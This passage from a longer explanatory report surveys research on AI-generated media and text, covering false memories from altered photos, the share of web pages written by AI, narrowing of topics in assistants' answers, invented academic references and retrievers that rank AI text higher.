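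The items are not a representative sample, and the figures for harm are judgements of what could happen rather than measurements of actual harm. The main results also do not separate deliberate from accidental cases, although some of the categories hint at the difference. Scams are deliberate, for example, while a chatbot's false statements are usually not intended by anyone.

Full Fact's site also describes a viral AI video that falsely showed Bill Gates saying a billion people would die from water shortages by 2027. Deception is the most likely explanation, because someone had to choose those words for him, but the video could also have been a joke that spread without its context. The maker of the Arendt clip clearly did not set out to deceive. The mushroom cloud falls somewhere between the two. Nobody has yet measured what share of misleading generated images falls into each group.

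The amount of AI-generated false content is growing, at least among the claims that fact-checkers choose to examine. It now makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to the organisation's *What's the harm?* (2026).

### Altered pictures and false memories

Pictures can also change what people remember of things they saw for themselves. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested this at MIT with 200 people in the United States. They spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs, which ranged from a wedding to politicians shaking hands, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of about 50 people then each looked at a different second set of pictures.

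One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had altered half the photographs with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups watched five-second AI-generated videos that the researchers had made from either the original photographs or the altered set. Participants then answered a question about each original photograph and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for the 12 photographs that had altered versions and omits "unsure" answers.

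| What the group saw second | False memories | Correct memories | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the same photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-altered photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of altered photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw the same photographs twice still got nearly one question in five wrong, so ordinary forgetting and guessing account for some of the errors in every group. Compared with that group, people who saw altered photographs had 1.5 more false memories out of a possible 12, and people who saw videos of altered photographs had 2.4 more. The small increase for videos of unaltered photographs could be due to chance. Only the people who saw videos of altered photographs were clearly more confident in their false memories than those who saw the originals twice.

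Changes to the surroundings, such as the time of day, were especially effective at creating false memories, which rose from 9.5% among people who saw the same photographs to 33.3% among those who saw videos of altered ones. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of the media made a significant difference. Participants were tested only minutes after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how long the false memories last.

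The researchers altered the photographs on purpose, but phones now alter photographs for people who only want a nicer picture. Google's Best Take feature, for example, combines the best parts of several shots. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine an automatic filter that removes a bystander from a photograph and keeps no original. If the photograph later turned out to show a crime scene, its owner might sincerely testify that nobody had been standing there.

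News reports from October 2026 almost certainly describe this same experiment, so they don't independently confirm it. *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026) describes a recent MIT study that had featured in the *Washington Post*. *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same newspaper report, mentions 24 photographs, 200 participants and the MIT professor Pattie Maes, who co-wrote the 2024 paper.

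A newer experiment found a larger effect using text. Mattea Sim of Georgetown University and colleagues showed 331 people an animated video of a red car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, the participants read a summary, which was accurate for some and inaccurate for others. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people who read an accurate summary remembered the details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read an inaccurate one.

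The gap of 39 percentage points shows how much an error in a summary can affect memory, but not how often real summaries contain such errors. To examine that, Sim's team separately asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise animated traffic incidents. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central events, and 95% failed to mention that a car had hit a pedestrian. Such omissions may affect memory differently from the false details in the experiment. Still, police forces are trying out AI summaries of body-camera footage, and an officer who reads one before writing a statement could end up remembering the summary's version.

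### Remembering a claim but not its source

Psychologists explain many of these mistakes as source confusion, in which someone remembers a detail but is wrong about where it came from. A participant in the MIT experiment might correctly remember a military vehicle but place it in the first set of pictures instead of the second. The memory feels real because the person did see the vehicle.

In one experiment that IT之家 describes, people came up with some ideas with AI help and others without it, and a week later they had trouble telling which ideas had been their own. Other researchers got nearly half their participants to remember film remakes that were never made, including a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Such false memories do not depend on realistic video, since deepfakes have not consistently produced more of them than plain text.

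Source confusion makes loss of context worse. Someone might see the Arendt clip with its explanation, understand that it is a dramatisation, and months later remember only that Arendt once said something striking about totalitarian regimes.

Repetition adds to the problem because of the illusory truth effect, which Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Repetition is normally weak evidence that a claim is true, since several independent witnesses are more convincing than one. Copies of a generated picture all come from a single source, but they can feel like independent evidence.

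The British study allows for this by counting harm that may build up through repeated exposure to similar claims. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the harm of any one picture hard to test, because a viewer may forget the picture and keep the impression it left.

### How well people spot generated images

Much of this would matter less if people could reliably recognise generated images, but few think they can. Gulf Today reports that in a YouGov poll for Full Fact, just 3% of the British public said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs also note that studies typically find the task very hard. One study they cite, by Cooke and colleagues (2024), is titled *As Good As A Coin Toss*, and generators have improved since then.

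Looking harder may not help people much in spotting generated videos. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they watched real and generated videos. Where people looked depended less on whether a video was real than on whether they believed it was. Knowing that a video might be generated could turn passive watching into a search for oddities. Real videos also contain oddities, such as strange shadows and badly compressed faces, which a suspicious viewer can mistake for proof of fakery.

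Chatbots are not a dependable alternative. Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims, and more than one gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its own fact checks.

### Doubting what is real

People who cannot tell real from generated material may start to doubt all of it. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings about AI have this effect, in a November 2023 experiment with 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making AI art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four made by the researchers with AI, had really happened.

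The warning made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. People who saw it had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who watched nothing. Someone who would otherwise call half the items fake would now call about 54% of them fake. The researchers found no sign that the effect was weaker for genuine news.

Tulin and colleagues used an index called d′ (pronounced "d prime") to measure how well people told the items apart. It compares how often a person gives an answer when it is right with how often they give the same answer when it is wrong, and zero means no ability to tell the items apart. The average was 0.15, which corresponds to being right about 53% of the time for someone who doesn't favour either answer.

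Since most news that people see is accurate, general suspicion does more harm than good. Suppose 95 of every 100 items are genuine, and a warning makes a reader four percentage points more likely to reject any item. For every 500 items they see, the reader will reject about 19 more genuine ones and one more false one.

The effect in the experiment was small, and a separate measure of bias did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the art video scored between the other two groups and did not differ clearly from either. The researchers also chose items that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, so the results probably understate how well people do with everyday news. However, participants saw only one short video, while the public has now heard such warnings for years. In the YouGov poll, 48% of people said political misinformation had affected their trust in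 institutions such as the government and parliament.

Courts, newspapers and banks rely on recordings and documents partly because these used to be hard to forge. As forgery becomes easier, even a genuine recording proves less. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that as generated media become common, societies may rationally stop giving digital evidence any weight.

This could be rational. Suppose, for example, that a photograph of an event turns up 50% of the time if the event happened and 0.5% of the time if it didn't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the event had happened should raise that to about 92% on seeing the photograph. But if fakes are so easy to make that the photograph also turns up 25% of the time when the event didn't happen, the same person should raise their estimate only to about 18%.

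Ferrara describes two ways a society can go wrong: credulity (believing convincing fakes) and cynicism (believing nothing, including true evidence). Either one makes it easier to escape blame, since someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI. Everybody else has to spend extra time and money establishing what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

The argument works best for a photograph of unknown origin. Someone who knows that an experienced news photographer took a picture has no reason to assume that one such picture in four is fake. Discounting all digital evidence is rational only if people can no longer tell which sources are reliable. Ferrara's examples, which include a fake video meeting that cost a company large sums, show that determined deceivers can exploit misplaced trust, but not that the public has given up on evidence. The Canadian experiment found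 a shift in the direction Ferrara fears, but of only a few percentage points.

### What labels and provenance records achieve

Labelling generated content is the simplest remedy, but the memory experiments suggest that it does less than one might hope. False memories still increased even though Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants that the second set of pictures consisted of filtered versions and labelled the altered ones "AI-enhanced". Because no group saw the altered pictures without a label, the experiment can't show whether the label helped at all. Sim's team tested the effect of labelling more directly by telling some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News reports that the false details affected both groups equally.

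A viewer who sees a label such as "AI-enhanced" learns that something in the image has changed, but not what. If they don't know that someone added the military vehicle, they cannot correct their memory of the scene. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest labels that prompt people to think about accuracy. In other research, such prompts have made people less likely to share misinformation. A label naming the specific change might work better still, but neither experiment tested one.

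Labels also have to stay with an image when people copy it. A watermark, a signal hidden in the image itself, does this better than a caption. But Ferrara points out that people can remove, weaken or bypass watermarks, and that many generators don't add them. Software that tries to detect generated images without a watermark also makes mistakes, especially after someone has compressed or edited the file.

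A provenance record is a signed history that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, stating where the file came from and how it has been edited. Tampering with the record invalidates the signature. Ferrara considers this kind of traceable history more useful than detection for important decisions, because a court or newspaper needs to know that a recording is authentic, and a detector gives only a probability that it is fake.

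Such a record could have helped with several of the cases above, for example by showing that the airport video was old and came from Dubai, or that the Arendt lecture came from an AI model. But it would have had to survive each reposting, and platforms and screenshots often strip it out. A missing record proves little while most genuine photographs still lack one. If people took a missing record as a sign of fakery, they would wrongly dismiss much real evidence, including pictures from witnesses with old phones.

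Each of the pictures of judges could have an accurate label or provenance record showing that Stable Diffusion made it and still add to a false impression of how many judges are women.

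## How much web text is generated and how it differs from human writing

Web text rarely carries a label or a record of its origin, so readers usually can't tell whether a person wrote it. Much of the generated text online comes from people who didn't mean to mislead anyone but had little reason to check it.

### Why people publish text they haven't checked

Suppose a website earns half a cent in advertising for each visitor. An article by a writer paid $50 needs 10,000 visitors to cover its cost, while one generated by a model for five cents needs ten. The owner can publish hundreds of generated articles that hardly anyone reads and still make money. Paying someone $20 to check each one would eliminate the profit, and the site earns the same from adverts whether the article is true or false.

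NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a list of what it calls AI content farms. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, counted 3,749 of them as of 23 June 2026. A site qualifies if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-written content without significant human oversight, looks like an ordinary news site, and does not clearly disclose its use of AI. These sites typically have bland names, such as Times Business News, and publish dozens of articles a day. Many rely on automated advertising systems for income. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that these systems place adverts regardless of a site's quality.

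NewsGuard's list had 3,006 sites in March, so it grew by about 230 a month, somewhat slower than the 300 to 500 a month NewsGuard had reported. The real number of content farms is probably much higher. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, although that count may use looser criteria. NewsGuard's list also includes propaganda sites, so some of what the listed sites publish is deliberate deception.

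Some AI-powered content mills start as news sites that already have readers. Longtime readers of a local news site may not notice that its reporters have gone. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which turned such sites into content mills. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, at least temporarily, after an investigation by the technology site Futurism.

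Many generated pages probably have more ordinary origins. A roofing firm that wants to appear in search results may publish a page for every town it serves, and a shop may need descriptions of 2,000 products. The owner wants pages that sound professional and may never read most of them. Other people use AI to write in a second language or to tidy up a draft. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth of generated text mainly to money rather than a coordinated plan, though they rely on earlier work for this and did not study motives themselves.

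### Counting generated pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how much of the web AI has written. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. The pages were sampled from 71 of these monthly snapshots, starting in January 2019.

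The researchers couldn't read all 5.1 million pages, so they used detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing. The main detector flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web. It caught only 72% of the texts in a standard set of AI-written English. In other languages, it caught 36%.

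Anyone who knows both rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 20% of English pages, for example, the true share is (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 23%. If it flags 4.5%, the true share is zero. Visokay and colleagues' model is a more elaborate version of this that estimates false alarms separately for different languages, kinds of site and text lengths, and uses a second detector on English pages.

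False alarms are easy to measure only on old pages. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, AI may be writing more of the web, or the detector may be raising more false alarms (for instance, because people have begun to write like chatbots). The 24% figure depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same, which nobody has been able to check. Different versions of the model that kept this assumption gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, while a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate keep drifting gave a range of 9% to 22%.

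In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure. They found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages purely in English, so the disagreement is larger than their overall figure suggests.

Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten. They calculate that their main detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages without that filter. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI text that their detector missed.

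Studies of new text give higher figures. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI had written or helped write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing company Graphite, in which AI's share of new articles rose to 48% within two years of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed around 50% since January 2025.

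| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite, reported by The Star | New articles, since January 2025 | about 50% |

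AI's share of new text is higher than its share of the whole web mainly because the whole web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. These older pages also explain how AI's share of new articles can level off while its share of all pages keeps rising. If half of each year's new pages come from AI, its share of all pages will gradually approach half. The older pages don't explain why the rise has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since then.

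Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, which matches Dolezal and colleagues' figure. But as Pew Research Center acknowledges, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date. Those pages aren't a random sample, so the match may be partly coincidence.

A detector accurate enough to estimate the share of web text that is AI-generated can still be wrong about a particular text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

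### Why a share of pages is not a share of reading

These estimates count each page once, no matter how many people read it. Suppose AI writes 24 of every 100 pages, and each of those gets 5 readers while each human-written page gets 50. AI would then account for 24% of the pages but only about 3% of the reading.

Generated text seems to be more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites using PageRank, which scores a site by how many others link to it and how important those others are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, a group of about 900 that includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least central sites, which make up 90% of all sites and are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The gap barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences in language,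 length and type of address. AI text also appeared on about 6% of pages on government and university sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

A site's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Over the whole period, the most central group of sites held about 4% of pages but 30% of this reader's time. Combining each group's share of time with its estimate for August 2026 suggests that AI text would take up roughly 16% to 21% of the reader's time, which is less than 24%, but not dramatically less.

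Nobody has yet measured AI's share of everything people read. Readers return to favourite sites and follow search results rather than clicking at random, and a search result can bring an obscure page to a large audience. Common Crawl misses most of the big social media platforms and anything behind a login, and a chatbot's private answers never appear on a public page. Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

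### What changed on the web as generated text spread

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether six common fears about AI text have come true. They drew 33 monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and kept only English text. They ran the longest paragraph on each page through an AI-text detector. For each fear, they chose a measure and checked whether it rose or fell with AI's share of the month's text. They also asked 853 American adults whether they shared these fears, with about 300 answering each question.

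| Fear | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 61% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False statements become more common | 75% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Texts get longer but say less | 61% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual writing styles disappear | 83% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

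The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the results for the range of ideas and for cheerfulness meet that standard, and both would still do so after a correction for running six tests. (The survey shares for false statements add up to 110% in the paper, so the 75% may be a misprint.)

To measure the range of ideas, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then scored pairs of texts for similarity, where 1 means matching in meaning and 0 means unrelated. Websites with AI text averaged 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other websites, but both scores are close to zero, as expected for random web pages. The difference in tone was much larger. The average positive sentiment score was 0.70 on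 websites with AI text and 0.34 on the rest.

These differences may reflect who uses AI as much as how AI changes writing. A shop selling garden furniture is more likely to sound cheerful than a court or a newspaper, whoever writes its pages. If shops took up AI faster than courts did, generated text would look more positive and more alike even if the model copied each owner's style perfectly. Visokay and colleagues' figures for .com and government addresses suggest that something like this has happened. Comparing human and generated pages about the same products or events would be a better test of how AI itself changes writing.

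The result for style also needs some care, because Dolezal and colleagues measured style by checking which three-letter sequences two texts had in common. This crude method would barely detect more frequent use of certain words. Bestvater and colleagues looked directly for patterns typical of AI writing. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes and words that AI models use often, such as "delve" and "testament", became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent. These patterns do little to distort anyone's picture of the world, but they show that models' tendencies reach the web at large.

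### Why the study of errors settles little

Most surprisingly, Dolezal and colleagues found that false statements did not become more common as AI text spread. They conclude that factual accuracy may not currently be a concern for online discourse, but the evidence is too limited to support that conclusion.

To measure errors, the researchers had a language model pick out up to five checkable claims from each website. Fifty people then each looked for evidence on the claims from five articles. They therefore covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month, which contained no more than about 38 claims per month.

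Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false, compared with 10% on AI-generated pages. As AI's share of pages grows from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. But in a sample of 38 claims, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by three or four points, so the study could easily miss a twofold difference in error rates between AI and human pages. It is better evidence against more extreme possibilities, such as most AI-generated claims being false.

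The method also counts a claim as an error only if a checker found reliable evidence against it, so claims with too little or conflicting evidence are not counted as errors. This can hide false claims, because language models tend to invent details about obscure people and events, and a checker may find no evidence for or against those details. If a generated page gives a false founding date for a village bakery, the checker will probably answer "not enough evidence", and the page will look as accurate as one with the right date.

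AI's share of new text rose fairly steadily between 2022 and 2025, so it will correlate with anything else that rose or fell steadily in those years. An improvement in accuracy elsewhere on the web could have hidden a decline caused by AI. The two positive results have the same problem, although the direct comparison between the two groups of websites gives them some extra support.

Dolezal and colleagues have a good point about the survey, though. Fear of falsehoods could make people more suspicious of accurate text, much as the warning video did in the Canadian experiment. Among people who either agreed or disagreed, those who seldom used AI agreed with the six fears more often than regular users did (88% versus 76%).

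### How true statements can mislead

Like the pictures of judges, generated text can give readers a wrong sense of proportion without any false statements. With text, much depends on which points come first and which ones readers see repeatedly.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people writing about how to cut carbon emissions would lead with renewable energy, 20 with nuclear power, 20 with a carbon tax, and 20 with changes in how people live and travel. A model that always picks the most common answer will lead with renewable energy every time. Each article may be accurate, but none will lead with the other three approaches. Readers can't easily notice this, because they would have to compare many articles and know something about the subject from other sources.

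Tone can mislead in the same way. A hotel may truthfully praise its pool and view on its page without mentioning the building site next door. Readers allow for this in advertising but are less likely to do so in what looks like a neutral guide.

Any writer has to choose what to mention, and people also choose badly. Newspapers, for example, have always given some subjects too much attention. But newspapers have different owners, staff and politics, so they often leave out different things. Whether generated text is worse depends partly on whether different models leave out the same things.

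### Models that make the same choices

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured which topics models mention and which they leave out. They asked each of 29 models for the best way to tackle climate change, in 64 wordings, 50 times each. Another model then picked out the key terms from the 92,800 answers, and the researchers sorted the terms into 48 topics, such as renewable energy and carbon pricing.

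Most of the models came in pairs or threes from the same family, so the researchers could compare base models with their post-trained assistant versions. Post-training narrowed the range of answers in every kind of comparison, and larger models' answers were narrower still. Renewable energy gained the most in the answers, while nuclear power, political and social change, and alternative economic systems became less common.

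The paper states that renewable energy became about 45 times more likely to appear in the larger assistants' answers. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change for a common topic. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 45 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92% of answers, so the topic would appear between four and five times as often, which is still a large change.

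Post-training is probably the reason. A base model roughly reproduces the spread of views in its training text. Post-training then rewards answers that people rate highly. If most raters slightly prefer the answer about renewable energy, the model can learn to give it nearly every time.

The same thing happened when the researchers asked about poverty and homelessness. The assistants mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often than the base models did, and mentioned pension reform and reform of landlords' practices less often.

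Not all of this narrowing is harmful. Base models ramble, and some of the variety that post-training removes is wrong or offensive, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, which forces omissions. Someone who asked for a full overview would surely see more topics. And if renewable energy is the best answer, giving it every time is not a distortion. The study shows which topics become more or less common, but it has no independent standard for how often each should appear.

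The choices also changed between generations of models. Cheaper versions of leading commercial models from early 2026, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older assistants and promoted carbon pricing more strongly. On most other topics, they had the same tendencies as the older assistants, but stronger, mentioning a topic either nearly always or almost never. A reader's impression of nuclear power could therefore depend on which year's model wrote the article, even if nothing had changed in the energy industry.

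Asking a second company's model seems to add less variety than one would hope. Peter and colleagues cite two relevant studies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) put a wide range of real users' questions to language models and found that a model tends to repeat itself and that different models tend to give similar answers. Wright and colleagues (2026) compared 27 models with ordinary web searches and found that the models made a significantly narrower set of claims than even a basic search turned up.

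This similarity makes agreement between chatbots weak evidence. They learn from much the same text and go through similar post-training, so getting the same answer from three of them confirms it less than a user may think. If the answer is wrong, the result is a correlated error, a mistake that many people receive because they rely on the same model or source. Omissions can spread in the same way, and some researchers fear that they could eventually shrink what a society knows, which they call knowledge collapse.

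### Ways to bring variety back

Users can recover some variety by asking differently. Peter and colleagues told the four commercial models to brainstorm solutions that were as different as possible before answering the original question. The final answers alone covered a wider range than before, and renewable energy no longer appeared in almost all of them. But alternative economic systems were still close to absent, and clean transport, which the models had mentioned before, became rarer. Users also have to suspect that something is missing to try this method.

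ClimateGPT, a model specially trained to answer questions about climate change, kept more variety than any of the general assistants, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models. Peter and colleagues take this as support for having many specialised models instead of a few general ones. But ClimateGPT is only one model on one subject, and its answers too had little about alternative economic systems.

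Web search is the other obvious remedy, since Wright and colleagues found more variety in search results than in models' answers. A model that reads several pages before it writes could pass on some of that variety. How much depends on which pages the search system supplies and how the model uses them. Peter and colleagues did not test models with search, but they warn that a model's leanings can persist even when the pages it reads don't reflect them.

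## How search engines and model training reuse generated text

Web search can add variety to a model's answers only if the pages it finds draw on different sources, and models now write some of those pages. A false sentence on one of these pages can appear in a search result, then in an AI answer, and then in an article by someone who trusted the answer. Developers may later collect this text to train new models.

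### A paper that nobody wrote

Invented academic references are easier to trace than most false statements, which change their wording as they spread. A reference's title stays much the same, and readers can check whether the paper exists.

In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, came across a manuscript that cited a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". The reference was plausible because he works on those subjects and has published in the journal it named. When he searched for the title, he found another version, dated 2022 and in a different journal, that listed his real co-author Nelli Piattoeva and that they hadn't written either. Williamson described this in a January 2026 blog post, which Pam (2026) reposted as *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*.

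The false reference may have begun with a human mistake. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that the reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work. Some were in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The dates may be wrong because the papers came from poor sources, but researchers were copying references carelessly long before AI. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

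Whatever its origin, the reference then turned up in search results. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it sometimes creates an entry for the missing work. This is useful for real books and articles that aren't online, but an invented article gets the same kind of entry, with a citation count that rises each time someone cites it.

When Tay, a librarian in Singapore, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it replied that the article existed. As evidence, it gave a journal's web page that only cited the article. The paid version sometimes recognised the reference as false after finding a social media post that exposed it, though this depended on how the question was worded.

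An author who checks a reference this way may then cite it, creating one more page that seems to confirm it. The web comic *xkcd* called this kind of loop "citogenesis" when describing how errors pass from Wikipedia into published articles, which Wikipedia's editors then cite as proof. Nobody knows how many of the 43 citations came from AI answers. Some authors probably copied the reference from another paper or from Google Scholar.

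The last step, into a new model's training data, is the least certain. *GhostCite*, a 2026 analysis of citation validity, warns that models trained on papers with false references may reproduce them. Tay doubts that this happens often, because any one false reference makes up a tiny part of the training data. Tay knows of no study that has tested it.

A model could also invent the same reference again without having seen it. A follow-up study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, found that invented references recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. In ten AI-generated essays on the subject, the study also found one reference that exactly matched the most common version of the false one. The match alone can't show whether the model had learned the reference, found it online or combined the same likely parts again.

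### How many invented references get through

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. To estimate how many references AI had invented, they measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, because typing errors and obscure books have always produced some. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

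In August 2025, the share of references that were invented ranged from about one in 480 on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers that journals have not yet reviewed, to one in 52 on SSRN, a similar site used mostly by social scientists. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv, a large site for unreviewed papers, get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had untraceable references and were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

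A stricter count gives a much lower total but a similar trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found that 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for biomedical journals works out to about one invented reference for every seven papers. Part of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if its title was missing from the major databases and its identification number belonged to something else, so they would miss many invented references that had no number.

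Invented references can distort a reader's sense of who matters in a field. Zhao and colleagues matched the names in these references to real researchers where they could, and found that those researchers had 68.8% more publications than people cited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to be by prominent authors, which suggests that models recommend well-known people even when the references they give are real.

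Some academic search tools guard against made-up references by letting the model write only a code for each paper it has retrieved. Ordinary software then checks the code and replaces it with the full reference from a database, so the model can't make up a title. When Tay tested 100 references from such tools, almost none were false. The tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and most claims on the web have no database to check them against.

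### Why some search systems rank AI text higher

A false page does little harm if nobody finds it, so much depends on how search systems rank pages. An older method, BM25, counts the words a page shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A newer method, the neural retriever, turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. Developers usually train it on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, so that it learns to score those passages above others.

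Source bias is the tendency of some search systems to rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues first reported it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024). They used the language model Llama 2 to paraphrase human passages, put both versions in one collection and compared their rankings. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the result. On a set of scientific claims, a retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant AI version first for 24.7%.

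An early explanation for why retrievers rank AI text higher was that AI text is more predictable, and that retrievers built from language models score predictable text as more relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever's underlying network. The more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score about half the time or less, which is no better than chance.

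Training explains the bias better. The table shows how the retriever Contriever ranked passages for real questions after different kinds of training. Many developers train retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with marked passages.

| Contriever's training with marked passages | Correct human version first | Correct AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
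| Human passages from the test's own subject area | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| AI rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever therefore has no built-in preference for AI text. It ranked human versions higher before this training and much higher after training on suitable human passages. The last row suggests a possible loop in which developers train retrievers on a web with more generated text, and those retrievers then rank generated text higher.

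The pattern has exceptions. Training on human passages about science gave mixed results. One of the four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on MS MARCO still ranked human versions slightly higher on the questions in the table.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked for relevance favoured AI versions on every dataset, although nine of those 70 results could be due to chance. The other eight had no consistent preference.

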